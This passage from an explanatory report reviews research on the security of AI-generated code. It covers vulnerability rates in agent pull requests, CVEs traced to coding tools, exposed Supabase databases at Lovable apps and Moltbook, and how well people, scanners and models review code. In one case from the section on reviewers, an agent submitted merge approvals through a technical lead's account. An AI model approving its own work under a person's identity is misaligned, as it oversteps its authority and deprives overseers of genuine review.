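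High-risk alerts are more informative, and the two groups had nearly equal rates of them, at 0.514 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines. The results varied by language, with AI code having more high-risk alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

The human code is older by design, so changes in how a project's developers worked could explain part of any difference. Over the following 90 days, developers also edited the AI code more often and took longer to stop changing it, although a minority of commits accounted for most of this. Repeated edits can mean that the code had faults or that people were still building that part of the project.

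### Pull requests from five agents

Labelled files mostly show how people used chatbots. Kraishan (2026) studied agents directly in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, using 33,596 pull requests from Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and 4,027 from people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

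Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written into the code. The search was possible for 8,933 pull requests, including some the projects never accepted. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents were less likely to leave passwords and keys in the code (0.9% against 2.2%), and none of the eight weaknesses was clearly more common in their work. Per line of code, the differences between each agent and the human group were negligible.

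Claude Code was the exception, with a pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, or only about 23 of 241. Its pull requests were also far bigger than the others, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, and a longer change has more places for a flaw to occur.

Kraishan also counted reverts, in which a project undoes a change it has already accepted. To find them, Kraishan searched for commit messages suggesting a revert in the most heavily changed file within 90 days.

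| Author | Accepted pull requests followed by a revert |
|---|---:|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Codex supplied about three quarters of the accepted agent pull requests, so any combined figure mostly reflects Codex. The published rates imply that 7.7% of all agent changes led to a revert, compared with 13.0% for the four agents other than Codex.

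Differences between the projects also complicate the comparison with humans. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. The rest came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample, which may have had easier tasks or looser standards. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may well choose the simpler ones.

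Pattern searches are also crude. An early version of Kraishan's search counted ordinary import lines as path traversal, which inflated that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected the error. The search can't establish that an attacker could exploit any of the flaws it finds.

### When an agent writes nearly everything

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used logs from developers who had installed a tool that records their sessions with coding agents and tracks which lines came from the agent, so there was no need to guess who wrote what. By September 2026 the logs covered almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories.

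In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. Some of these users may have read every line, since the figure measures only who wrote the code. In another 25%, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. The rest were mixed.

The team ran the static analyser Semgrep on each project before and after a commit and counted the new security alerts in the files the commit changed. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 alerts per 1,000 lines, mixed ones 0.15 and human-only ones 0.12. Vibe-coded commits also removed old alerts at twice the human rate, 0.08 per 1,000 lines against 0.04, but this offset little of the difference in new alerts.

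The comparison is less reliable than the precise logs make it look. The combined rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits can have contributed only a few percent of the added lines. Most of the lines must have come from human-only commits, and people are unlikely to have typed them all by hand in a quarter of the sessions. Some were probably copied libraries or files generated by other software, which could add thousands of lines with few alerts and make human code look safer than it is.

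Baumann and colleagues also didn't match the projects or tasks in this comparison. Someone who lets an agent write everything may be building a new web application, which handles more input from strangers than a typical change to an established library. The volunteers were early users of a new tool, and about 16% of all sessions came from the toolmaker's own repository.

### Was agent code worse than human code?

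| Study and measure | AI or agent code | Human code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mao and colleagues, all alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| Mao and colleagues, high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
| Kraishan, pull requests with a suspicious pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Baumann and colleagues, new alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Mao and colleagues found that AI code was no worse than human code on serious alerts per line, and Kraishan found hardly any difference per line. Baumann and colleagues found that AI code was nearly four times worse per line when an agent had written almost everything. Kraishan also found that agents did slightly better than people per change overall, with large differences between products.

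The different scanners explain some of the disagreement, but the amount of human involvement may matter more. In Mao and colleagues' sample, a developer had chosen a piece of AI code, fitted it into an existing project and added a comment about it. Most of Kraishan's pull requests had to be accepted by the maintainers of a fairly popular project before they could count towards the revert rates. Baumann and colleagues' mixed sessions, in which a person wrote part of the code, had an alert rate close to the rate for human code.

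Generated code that people have worked on doesn't look clearly more dangerous than code people write themselves. Code that an agent wrote almost alone may well be more dangerous, but only one study supports this, and its human baseline is doubtful. Nobody has yet compared unreviewed agent code with human code written for the same tasks in the same projects.

All these studies are also limited by their scanners, which detect dangerous lines well but are poor at detecting that a necessary line is missing. The scanners can therefore overlook almost all cases of missing access control, one of the most common flaws when agents build whole applications.

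### From a published flaw back to the tool

An alert may be false, but a published vulnerability is usually real. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab starts with published vulnerabilities and traces them back to the code that caused them. The project's methodology page, Vibe Security Radar, describes the process, which has five main steps:

1. Software collects security advisories from public databases, including those for CVEs.
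2. It finds the commit that fixed each flaw, usually through a link in the advisory.
3. It takes the relevant lines from the fix and runs `git blame`, a command that shows which earlier commit last changed each line.
4. It checks that earlier commit for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or an agent's email address.
5. A language model reads the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the suspect commit really introduced the flaw.

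One of the Radar's cases is CVE-2026-31998, in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people connect to their chat accounts. An owner could restrict one of its chat channels to a list of users, but if the list was empty, OpenClaw let in everyone with access to the chat service instead of no one. The Radar attributes the code to Claude Code.

The third step is the least reliable. `git blame` finds the last commit that changed a line, but that commit may have changed only the formatting. If the fix adds a missing check, there is no faulty line to trace, so the software has to rely on nearby lines. The language model detects some of these errors but can introduce others.

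Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* linked 6 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 in February and 35 in March, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 for the last seven months of 2025, which brings the total to 74. A later version of the Radar website lists 78 cases up to 24 March, 43 of them critical or high in severity. In the summer, the public count still ended on 24 March, according to *Vibe Coding: bello e pericoloso*, an article in the Italian magazine Panorama.

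### Are there really five to ten times as many?

Zhao estimates that there are roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software, five to ten times the Radar's count. The main example is OpenClaw, which relied heavily on vibe coding and had more than 300 security advisories by March. Its developers had removed most of the signatures, so the Radar could confirm only about 20 cases.

OpenClaw alone could almost account for the lower figure. If AI code caused all 300 of its flaws, counting them instead of the 20 confirmed cases would raise the total from 74 to 354, nearly five times as many, even with no hidden cases elsewhere. That assumption is generous, because people also write faulty code in such projects.

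The upper figure is harder to support. Ten times 74 is 740, which leaves about 440 cases for all other projects, where the Radar had confirmed 54. The Radar would have to be missing seven out of every eight cases there. That is possible because many tools leave no trace, but a project whose developers removed the signatures is poor evidence of how many cases the Radar misses elsewhere.

The estimate covers only flaws that somebody found, published and fixed in public. The Radar had scanned 46,831 advisories, and only 24% came with a fix that it could examine. It cannot examine private company software. The number of flaws in all AI-written software could therefore be far above 700, but the difference can't be measured from the Radar's data.

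The count also doesn't show that AI code is worse than human code. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the advisories with a usable fix. That share can't be compared directly with Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits, which Zhao puts at over 4% in February for that tool alone. Many vulnerabilities come to light years after someone wrote the code, and most of the code behind these advisories probably predates coding agents. Zhao describes the count as a lower bound, not a ratio, in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

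### Why the count rose so quickly

The Radar recorded an average of about 2.6 cases a month in 2025 and 35 in March 2026, a 13-fold rise. Segal and colleagues counted at least 1,366 newly published advisories of every kind in GitHub's reviewed database that March, more than four times the monthly average for 2025. This suggests that the AI-linked share of advisories about tripled and that overall growth in advisories accounts for the rest of the rise, though the comparison is rough because the Radar also draws on other databases.

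A single project can also shift counts this small. Five of the ten newest cases on the Radar's page were in OpenClaw. Even if all of OpenClaw's roughly 20 confirmed cases belong to the first quarter of 2026, about 36 cases from other projects remain, or 12 a month, which is still more than four times the 2025 monthly average.

More generated code would raise the count even if its quality stayed the same. A move from Copilot's invisible suggestions to Claude Code's signed commits would also raise it, because the Radar would detect flaws that it used to miss. No published figures separate these two effects. Researchers could do so by counting the flaws in the signed commits Claude Code wrote each month and dividing by the number of those commits. A rising rate would suggest worse code, although flaws in newer code would need time to emerge.

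The rise is good evidence that vulnerabilities from AI tools are reaching more published software, but it gives little reason to think the tools are writing worse code.

### Two databases left open

The best-known exposures in vibe-coded applications came from a missing database rule, which no pattern search of the applications' code would have found.

Lovable is a service that builds web applications from a description. Many of these applications store their data with Supabase, a database company, and the visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database. These requests require a key, which anyone who opens the page can read. This is safe only if the database has rules, called row-level security, that limit which rows each visitor can see. Without them, a stranger can use the key to read the whole table.

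Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found this flaw in March 2025 in Linkable, a site that turns LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. Changing a request in the browser returned the data of all the site's users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase. As Palmer reported in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), 170 of them, or about 10%, had missing or inadequate rules. The exposed data included names, email addresses, payment details and secret keys for other services. Lovable disputed the CVE, saying that customers are responsible for protecting their applications' data.

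Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said publicly that he had not written a single line of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security company Wiz described finding a Supabase key in the site's code and a database without row-level security. Wiz's researchers could read about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for other services.

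An attacker could have changed posts on Moltbook, taken over any agent's account, or planted instructions that thousands of agents would read. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of Wiz's report.

In both cases, researchers found and reported the security flaw, and neither report establishes that criminals had exploited it first. But the applications worked normally for their owners, who had no reason to suspect a flaw.

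The Lovable scan is also some of the best field evidence on whether such errors happen by chance. It found the same omission in 170 separate applications, which points to a recurring weakness in the way the service built them. Not every application had the flaw, and the applications differed too much to show whether chance or the customer's request decided which ones did. This hardly matters to an attacker because, as Zhao points out in Georgia Tech's account, someone who finds a pattern in one AI-written project can search thousands of others for it.

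### Agents also repair vulnerabilities

Agents also remove flaws, so a count of only the flaws they introduce is incomplete. Segal and colleagues examined 35,774 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database and checked the commits linked in each one for signs of an agent.

They found such signs for 469 advisories. In 448 of these, the commit credited an AI tool directly. In the other 21, the commit had only added instructions or settings for an agent, which doesn't show that the agent helped with the repair. Claude appeared in 306 of the direct cases, Copilot in 57 and Cursor in 42. These counts differ partly because some tools are credited in commits more reliably than others.

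Two of the 469 advisories dated from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. Their share of all reviewed advisories rose from 0.05% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2026, and the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September. Fifty-three percent of the advisories were of high or critical severity, about the same as for other advisories from those months.

Comparing these 469 repairs with the Radar's 78 flaws doesn't show that agents do more good than harm. Repairs are recent, so an agent's signature is likely to be there, while the flaws they fix may date from before such signatures existed. The cited commit may also be a test or a copy of the fix for an older version, and a co-author line doesn't show how much the agent contributed. Segal and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs worked.

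In the laboratory study *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write short Python programs for 26 tasks and then fix the problems a second model found. The fixes cut the number of scanner alerts by 42% on average, and by 57% when the model also saw the scanners' results. But between 15% and 22% of the fixes, depending on the model and method, introduced at least one new type of alert.

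Surikov repeated each set-up ten times. On average, about 8 of the 26 tasks got the same verdict in all ten runs, so a repair that succeeds once may well fail the next time.

### Less time to fix a flaw

A vulnerability costs nothing until someone exploits it, so the damage depends on whether the owner or an attacker acts first. If an attacker finds a given flaw after m days on average, and is equally likely to find it on any day, the chance of an attack within t days is

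`1 - e^(-t/m)`

If the owner takes ten days to install a fix and attackers need 100 days on average to exploit the flaw, the chance of an attack before then is about 10%. If attackers need only ten days on average, the chance rises to 63%, even though the code is no worse.

AI is helping attackers work faster. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The news leaked before the fixes were ready. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites because they feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

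Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of the mass attacks that people had feared. PHP is much older than coding agents, and these accounts don't attribute the flaws to an agent. The case is still relevant because the same kind of audit will work on any public code, including code that an agent wrote and nobody read.

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the centre saw only familiar methods, which had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. The centre also said that sound security practice would stop nearly all of them.

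Some warnings are reaching defenders more slowly. GitHub automatically alerts projects that use a library with a known flaw, but only after its staff have reviewed the advisory. For advisories that projects had published on GitHub themselves, the median wait for review was 0.4 days from mid-2022 to August 2025, and 6.0 days for the more recent advisories in Segal and colleagues' comparison. From May 2026, the reviewers fell steadily further behind.

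Even a quick alert can't help with a flaw in an application's own code, such as a missing database rule, because there is no library to update. The owner has to find and fix the flaw, and if no one reviewed the code, they may be reading it for the first time during an attack.

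## Studies of review: what people, scanners and other models catch

How much an owner loses by skipping review depends on what the review would have caught. Researchers have tested people, scanners and other models as reviewers, but rarely on the same code, so the catch rates are hard to compare.

### Early experiments with programmers

Two 2022 experiments on whether programmers write less secure code with an AI assistant reached different conclusions. Both used early OpenAI models whose suggestions a person could accept, change or reject, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

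Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, five short tasks with security risks. Thirty-three had an AI assistant and 14 did not. One task was to open a file only if it was inside a particular folder. On that task, 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it.

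On a database task, the study reports SQL injection flaws in 36% of solutions written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it. That 7% is one of the 14 people who worked without the assistant, but the study's own breakdown of the answers implies three (21%), in which case the difference could easily be chance. Over all five tasks, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

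People with the assistant also rated their solutions as more secure on every task. Someone who trusts the code has less reason to review it closely. On the folder task, people who wrote insecure solutions gave the assistant an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from those who wrote secure ones.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found that using an AI assistant did little harm to code security. Fifty-eight students wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. About 63% of the bugs in the assisted group's programs were in code the students had written themselves.

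The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference in security on their one C task, and they found the clearest differences on tasks with well-known pitfalls, such as encryption and file paths.

People aren't a very safe baseline, either. In the 2026 experiment *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Nobody produced a fully secure program in either condition, although they knew that security would count.

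### How closely people read generated code

In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 of 14 participants caught security flaws that their task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that a profile page took the user's identity from the submitted form, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a catch rate reliably, but the result gives little reason to assume that a developer who looks at generated code will notice a missing protection.

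Believing that code came from a model may make people look at it for longer. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the same passage for longer when it had the label, up to 60% longer for complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed.

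Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether the extra time helped people find faults. The participants also knew they were being recorded and had only four files to read. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said the label had not changed how they judged the code, so developers' accounts may miss changes in how they read.

Reviewers may pay less attention to agent pull requests as they review more of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews, while the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approval of human pull requests fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in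 general.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving out of habit as their workload grew. They may be right, but agents also improved during 2025, and better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were as careful as before. The study has no measure of code quality that could separate these explanations.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of the same 33,596 agent pull requests Kraishan studied had received no review. Many of these projects may review very little code from anyone, so the figure doesn't show that they treat agents more casually than people. It is fairer to compare agent and human pull requests within the same projects.

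| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Adding the last two rows gives almost equal human involvement, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's, although Duma and colleagues emphasise how much of the reviewing AI does. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' work in these projects were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on people's work. The remaining comments include brief ones like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so these figures don't show how often someone read the code carefully.

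These pull requests date from before August 2025, and practice has changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' results, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes shallower.

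In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for the change, compared with 21.5% of human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't. The developer didn't write the code, so their reading can catch mistakes, but they probably share any misunderstanding in the request.

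An approval from a second account may not come from a second person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that at a London start-up, 71 of 263 merges in October 2026 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

Merge speed is also hard to interpret, because a quick merge could mean a careless review or an easy task. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than people's and discussed them less. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merges, but more comments for four of the five agents, and the overall differences in speed and comments were both negligible.

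Larger changes seem to wait longer for review. Kraishan found that Claude Code's pull requests, which were by far the largest, waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents'. Earlier research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that projects merged larger agent changes less often and closed most rejected ones without a comment on any particular line. None of these studies measured whether people miss more flaws in larger changes. People probably do, but how quickly detection falls as changes grow is unknown.

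### When output grows faster than review

Even careful reviewers can't catch flaws in code they don't have time to read. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 15% of them are vulnerable (all figures here are hypothetical). Its reviewers have time to read 500 changes, chosen at random, and they catch 60% of the vulnerable ones they read. Of the 150 vulnerable changes, they read 75 and catch 45, so the other 105 ship.

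If agents triple the output to 3,000 changes while review time stays the same, 450 changes are flawed. Reviewers still see only 75 of them and catch 45, so 405 ship. Nearly four times as many flawed changes reach users, even though the code is no worse and the reviewers are just as careful.

The general formula, when there are more changes than anyone can read, is

`flawed changes shipped = v × (N - d × R)`

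where N is the number of changes, v the share that are vulnerable, R the number that reviewers can read, and d the share of flaws they catch.

By this formula, more careful reading would barely help this company. If reviewers caught every flaw in the 500 changes they read, the number of flawed changes that ship would fall only from 405 to 375. Halving the share of changes that are vulnerable would cut it to about 203, so giving the agents better instructions might help more than improving review.

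The company could also have its reviewers glance at all 3,000 changes. If they caught 10% of the 450 flaws, they would match the original result of 45. It is unclear whether people could do that in a sixth of the time per change. Having software check every change and direct people to the riskiest ones may be more promising.

### What tests and scanners miss

**Functional tests** can pass code with serious security holes, as Endor Labs' results showed. Fowler reports that model-written tests that compile and pass are worse at detecting faults than human-written ones. One reason may be that the model puts the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test. Suppose a model assumes that an empty list of permitted users means "let everyone in", as in the OpenClaw vulnerability. It could write a test that confirms that behaviour, and the test would pass.

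**Static analysis** may look for a known dangerous command, or trace whether text from a user can reach a database query without a safety check. It uses little enough computing power to run on every change, but it often misses absent access rules because the code rarely specifies who should be allowed to see what.

Scanners also raise many alarms about minor matters. Clang-tidy, one of the scanners Mahmud and colleagues used on C++ programs, flagged 28% to 34% of the models' programs and 59% of the human-written ones. Warnings from another scanner, cppcheck, depended more on a program's length than on who wrote it. A team that investigated every flagged program would still have to read a large share of the code.

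**Memory checks**, or sanitizers, raise almost no false alarms because they report errors that actually happen as a program runs. But they only check code that a test runs. Mahmud and colleagues couldn't use them on 3,956 of their 8,918 programs, mostly because the tasks had no public tests. Sanitizers also don't detect flaws such as SQL injection or missing access control.

**Formal verification** uses mathematics to prove that a program obeys a rule, or to find an input that makes it break the rule. Mahmud and colleagues used a limited form called bounded model checking, which follows each loop only a fixed number of times, ten in their study. The tool they used, ESBMC, turns a program into a logical formula and searches for any input that would cause an error.

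Because of that limit, ESBMC can miss a real flaw. In one program, a loop counter became too large to store after about two billion passes. ESBMC followed the first ten passes and found no problem, while the sanitizers caught the error on three of eight test inputs. In another program, ESBMC found an error that no test had revealed, but the error occurred only with an input that the task's rules excluded.

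ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, even after the researchers edited them to help it parse them. Although ESBMC uses no language model, its verdicts also varied between runs, because it had 60 seconds per program and gets less done in that time on a busy computer. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on 537 programs.

Since the sanitizers and ESBMC mostly flagged different programs, Mahmud and colleagues recommend combining methods. This is sensible, but the small overlap makes the methods look more complementary than they are. ESBMC failed to flag 537 of the programs that the sanitizers caught (a different set from the 537 above), but it wrongly passed only 99 of these and reached no verdict on the other 438.

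### Models as reviewers

Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that Copilot's AI reviewer often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and mostly commented on minor issues such as style and typos.

The best models are now much better. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The models received each change with its description and the project's files, but no hint about the flaw. A model got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it had explained the actual cause.

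| Model | Flaws found | Average cost per change | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 minutes |
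| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 minutes |

Each model reviewed each change only once, so the differences among the top four could be chance. Cost and speed are therefore better reasons to choose between them.

The projects had merged all of these changes, so any people who reviewed them had missed the flaws. The top scores are therefore impressive, but they don't show that models review code better than people do, because the sample excludes every flaw that people caught before merging.

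The models found nearly three in four memory errors and about half of the mistakes in a program's logic. They detected about 70% of flaws when the cause lay in one file, but under 40% when it lay in five or more. The size of the code change made little difference.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it incorrectly. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory that the program had already released. All eight models reported something in the right file, but four reported that the program had failed to release the memory, which is almost the opposite mistake. A developer who investigated might have found the real flaw, or might have changed the code to fix a nonexistent memory leak.

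### The cost of false alarms

A reviewer could catch every flaw by objecting to every change, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues didn't measure a false-alarm rate, but they did give the models versions of the changes with the flaw repaired. The top four models reported only 4% to 14% fewer problems in these than in the flawed versions. Some of those reports may describe other real flaws, but a developer would still have to read them all.

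Models sometimes object to sound code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a systematic tendency to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. Anthropic's specialised review software, Defending Code, raised Opus 5.5's catch rate by 7.7 points, but at about ten times the cost and with more reports to read. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

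Suppose the company with 3,000 changes uses a model that flags 80% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones. It flags 360 flawed changes and 510 sound ones, so most of its warnings are false alarms. If reviewers spend all their time on flagged changes, they can read 500 of the 870, including about 207 flawed ones, and catch about 124 of those. The company still ships fewer flawed changes than it would without the model, 326 instead of 405.

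The result depends heavily on how common flaws are. If only 1% of changes were vulnerable, the same model would flag 24 flawed changes and 594 sound ones. Reviewers who found no flaw in twenty warnings in a row would probably start to skim them, much as people stop reading approval prompts for single commands.

### Do models share blind spots?

Together, the eight models in Yang and colleagues' study found 242 of the 265 flaws and missed 23. The four best models found 241, and the other four added only one. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would have been about 1 in 5,000, and together they would almost certainly have found all 265. Some flaws are evidently hard for every current model, so adding a second or third reviewer helps less than its individual catch rate suggests.

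A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

This doesn't establish that mixing models itself helped. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Only a third of the material was code, and Song couldn't verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

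Missing information can also look like a shared blind spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in a handful of short Python functions. Claude caught all the textbook errors every time, but when a bug depended on specialist rules that the reviewers hadn't seen, detection ranged from 0% to 100% across bugs and models. Switching to a different model doesn't supply a missing rule, such as a company's refund policy. This also helps explain why agents recognised most of their own flaws when Sun and colleagues asked them to look. Those flaws were known kinds of memory error, which a model can spot from the code alone.

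Review by a second model can make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems, then reviewed and rewrote the solutions without running them.

| Who wrote the solution | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

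GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Claude's faulty solutions but broke 13 correct ones. These figures measure correctness, not security, but they are a good reason to have a reviewing model comment on code rather than change it, or at least to retest any code it changes.

### Choosing among several solutions

Because an agent's output varies, a developer can generate several solutions and keep the best. With a perfect check, this works whenever at least one solution is correct, and pass@k measures how often that happens. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, using a perfect test to choose between Claude's original solution and GPT-5.5's rewrite would have solved 109 of the 116 problems, compared with 106 for Claude alone.

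Real checks make mistakes. Suppose each solution to a task has a probability v of being vulnerable. A check accepts a vulnerable solution with probability m and a sound one with probability a. If the developer keeps the first solution that passes, the probability that it is vulnerable is

`v × m / [v × m + (1 - v) × a]`

This formula doesn't depend on the number of solutions, so generating more of them doesn't make the one that passes any safer, although it does make it more likely that one will pass.

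For example, suppose 40% of solutions are vulnerable. Functional tests that ignore security accept vulnerable and secure solutions equally often, so 40% of the accepted solutions are vulnerable too. Generating more solutions doesn't change that share, but a security check that rejects three quarters of the vulnerable solutions and accepts 90% of the secure ones would lower it to about 16%.

When a check misses some vulnerabilities, retrying until it accepts a solution can make a developer more likely to end up with vulnerable code. Suppose every solution an agent generates for a task is vulnerable and the check wrongly accepts 10% of them at random. A developer who stops after one attempt accepts vulnerable code 10% of the time, while one who retries up to ten times does so about 65% of the time.

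Mahmud and colleagues found that 14 of the models' 764 programs that passed every test still triggered a memory or arithmetic error, so passing tests leaves some risk even in short programs. Surikov studied repeated repair and judged the repaired code with two scanners. In the version of the experiment where the same scanners' output guided the repairs, 65% to 75% of programs had no alerts left, depending on the model. But a program can stop triggering an alert and still be vulnerable, so a fair evaluation needs a check that wasn't used in the repair.

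### Does a person have to read every line?

Developers disagree strongly about whether people still need to review code themselves. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. Some writers argue that AI reviewers, or an agent's checks of its own work, can replace human review. Others warn that developers who stop reading the code gradually lose their understanding of the software, which makes later problems harder to notice and fix. These documents show what people believe, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that the sample over-represents enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell.

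The best argument for having people read the code is that automated checks miss some important problems. Scanners struggle with missing access rules, a model may lack information about what the business needs, and all eight of Yang and colleagues' reviewers missed the same 23 flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said in February 2026 that curl had fixed more than a hundred issues found by AI tools, but that such tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix", as Fowler reports. His experience supports having a person judge the tools' findings, but not necessarily read every line, which takes much more time.

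There is little evidence that reading every line works. Only one of the 14 participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* found an unmentioned flaw without the assistant's help, and people had merged all 265 vulnerable changes that Yang and colleagues collected. Requiring someone to read everything may also lead to quick approvals when there is more code than anyone has time to read.

Models have found three quarters of such flaws, in some cases for less than a dollar each, in tests on known flaws in large, established C, C++ and Rust projects. People mostly propose to skip human reading for small, low-stakes programs, often web applications where the typical flaw is a missing access rule, so the evidence for relying on automated checks is weakest for those programs.

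The stakes are also easy to misjudge. Linkable and Moltbook didn't sound like critical systems, but both exposed private data. The stakes depend on what a program can access. A script that renames copies of holiday photos can reasonably go unread if it can't access the originals, but a sign-up form for a small club deserves careful review because it stores people's names and addresses.

It makes sense for most teams to run automated checks on everything and have people read the code that controls logins, permissions, payments and deletion. How much more people should read depends on how good the team's reviewers are. To measure that, a team can plant known flaws in a test copy of its project, send the changes through its normal review process, and count how many flaws the people and the software each catch.
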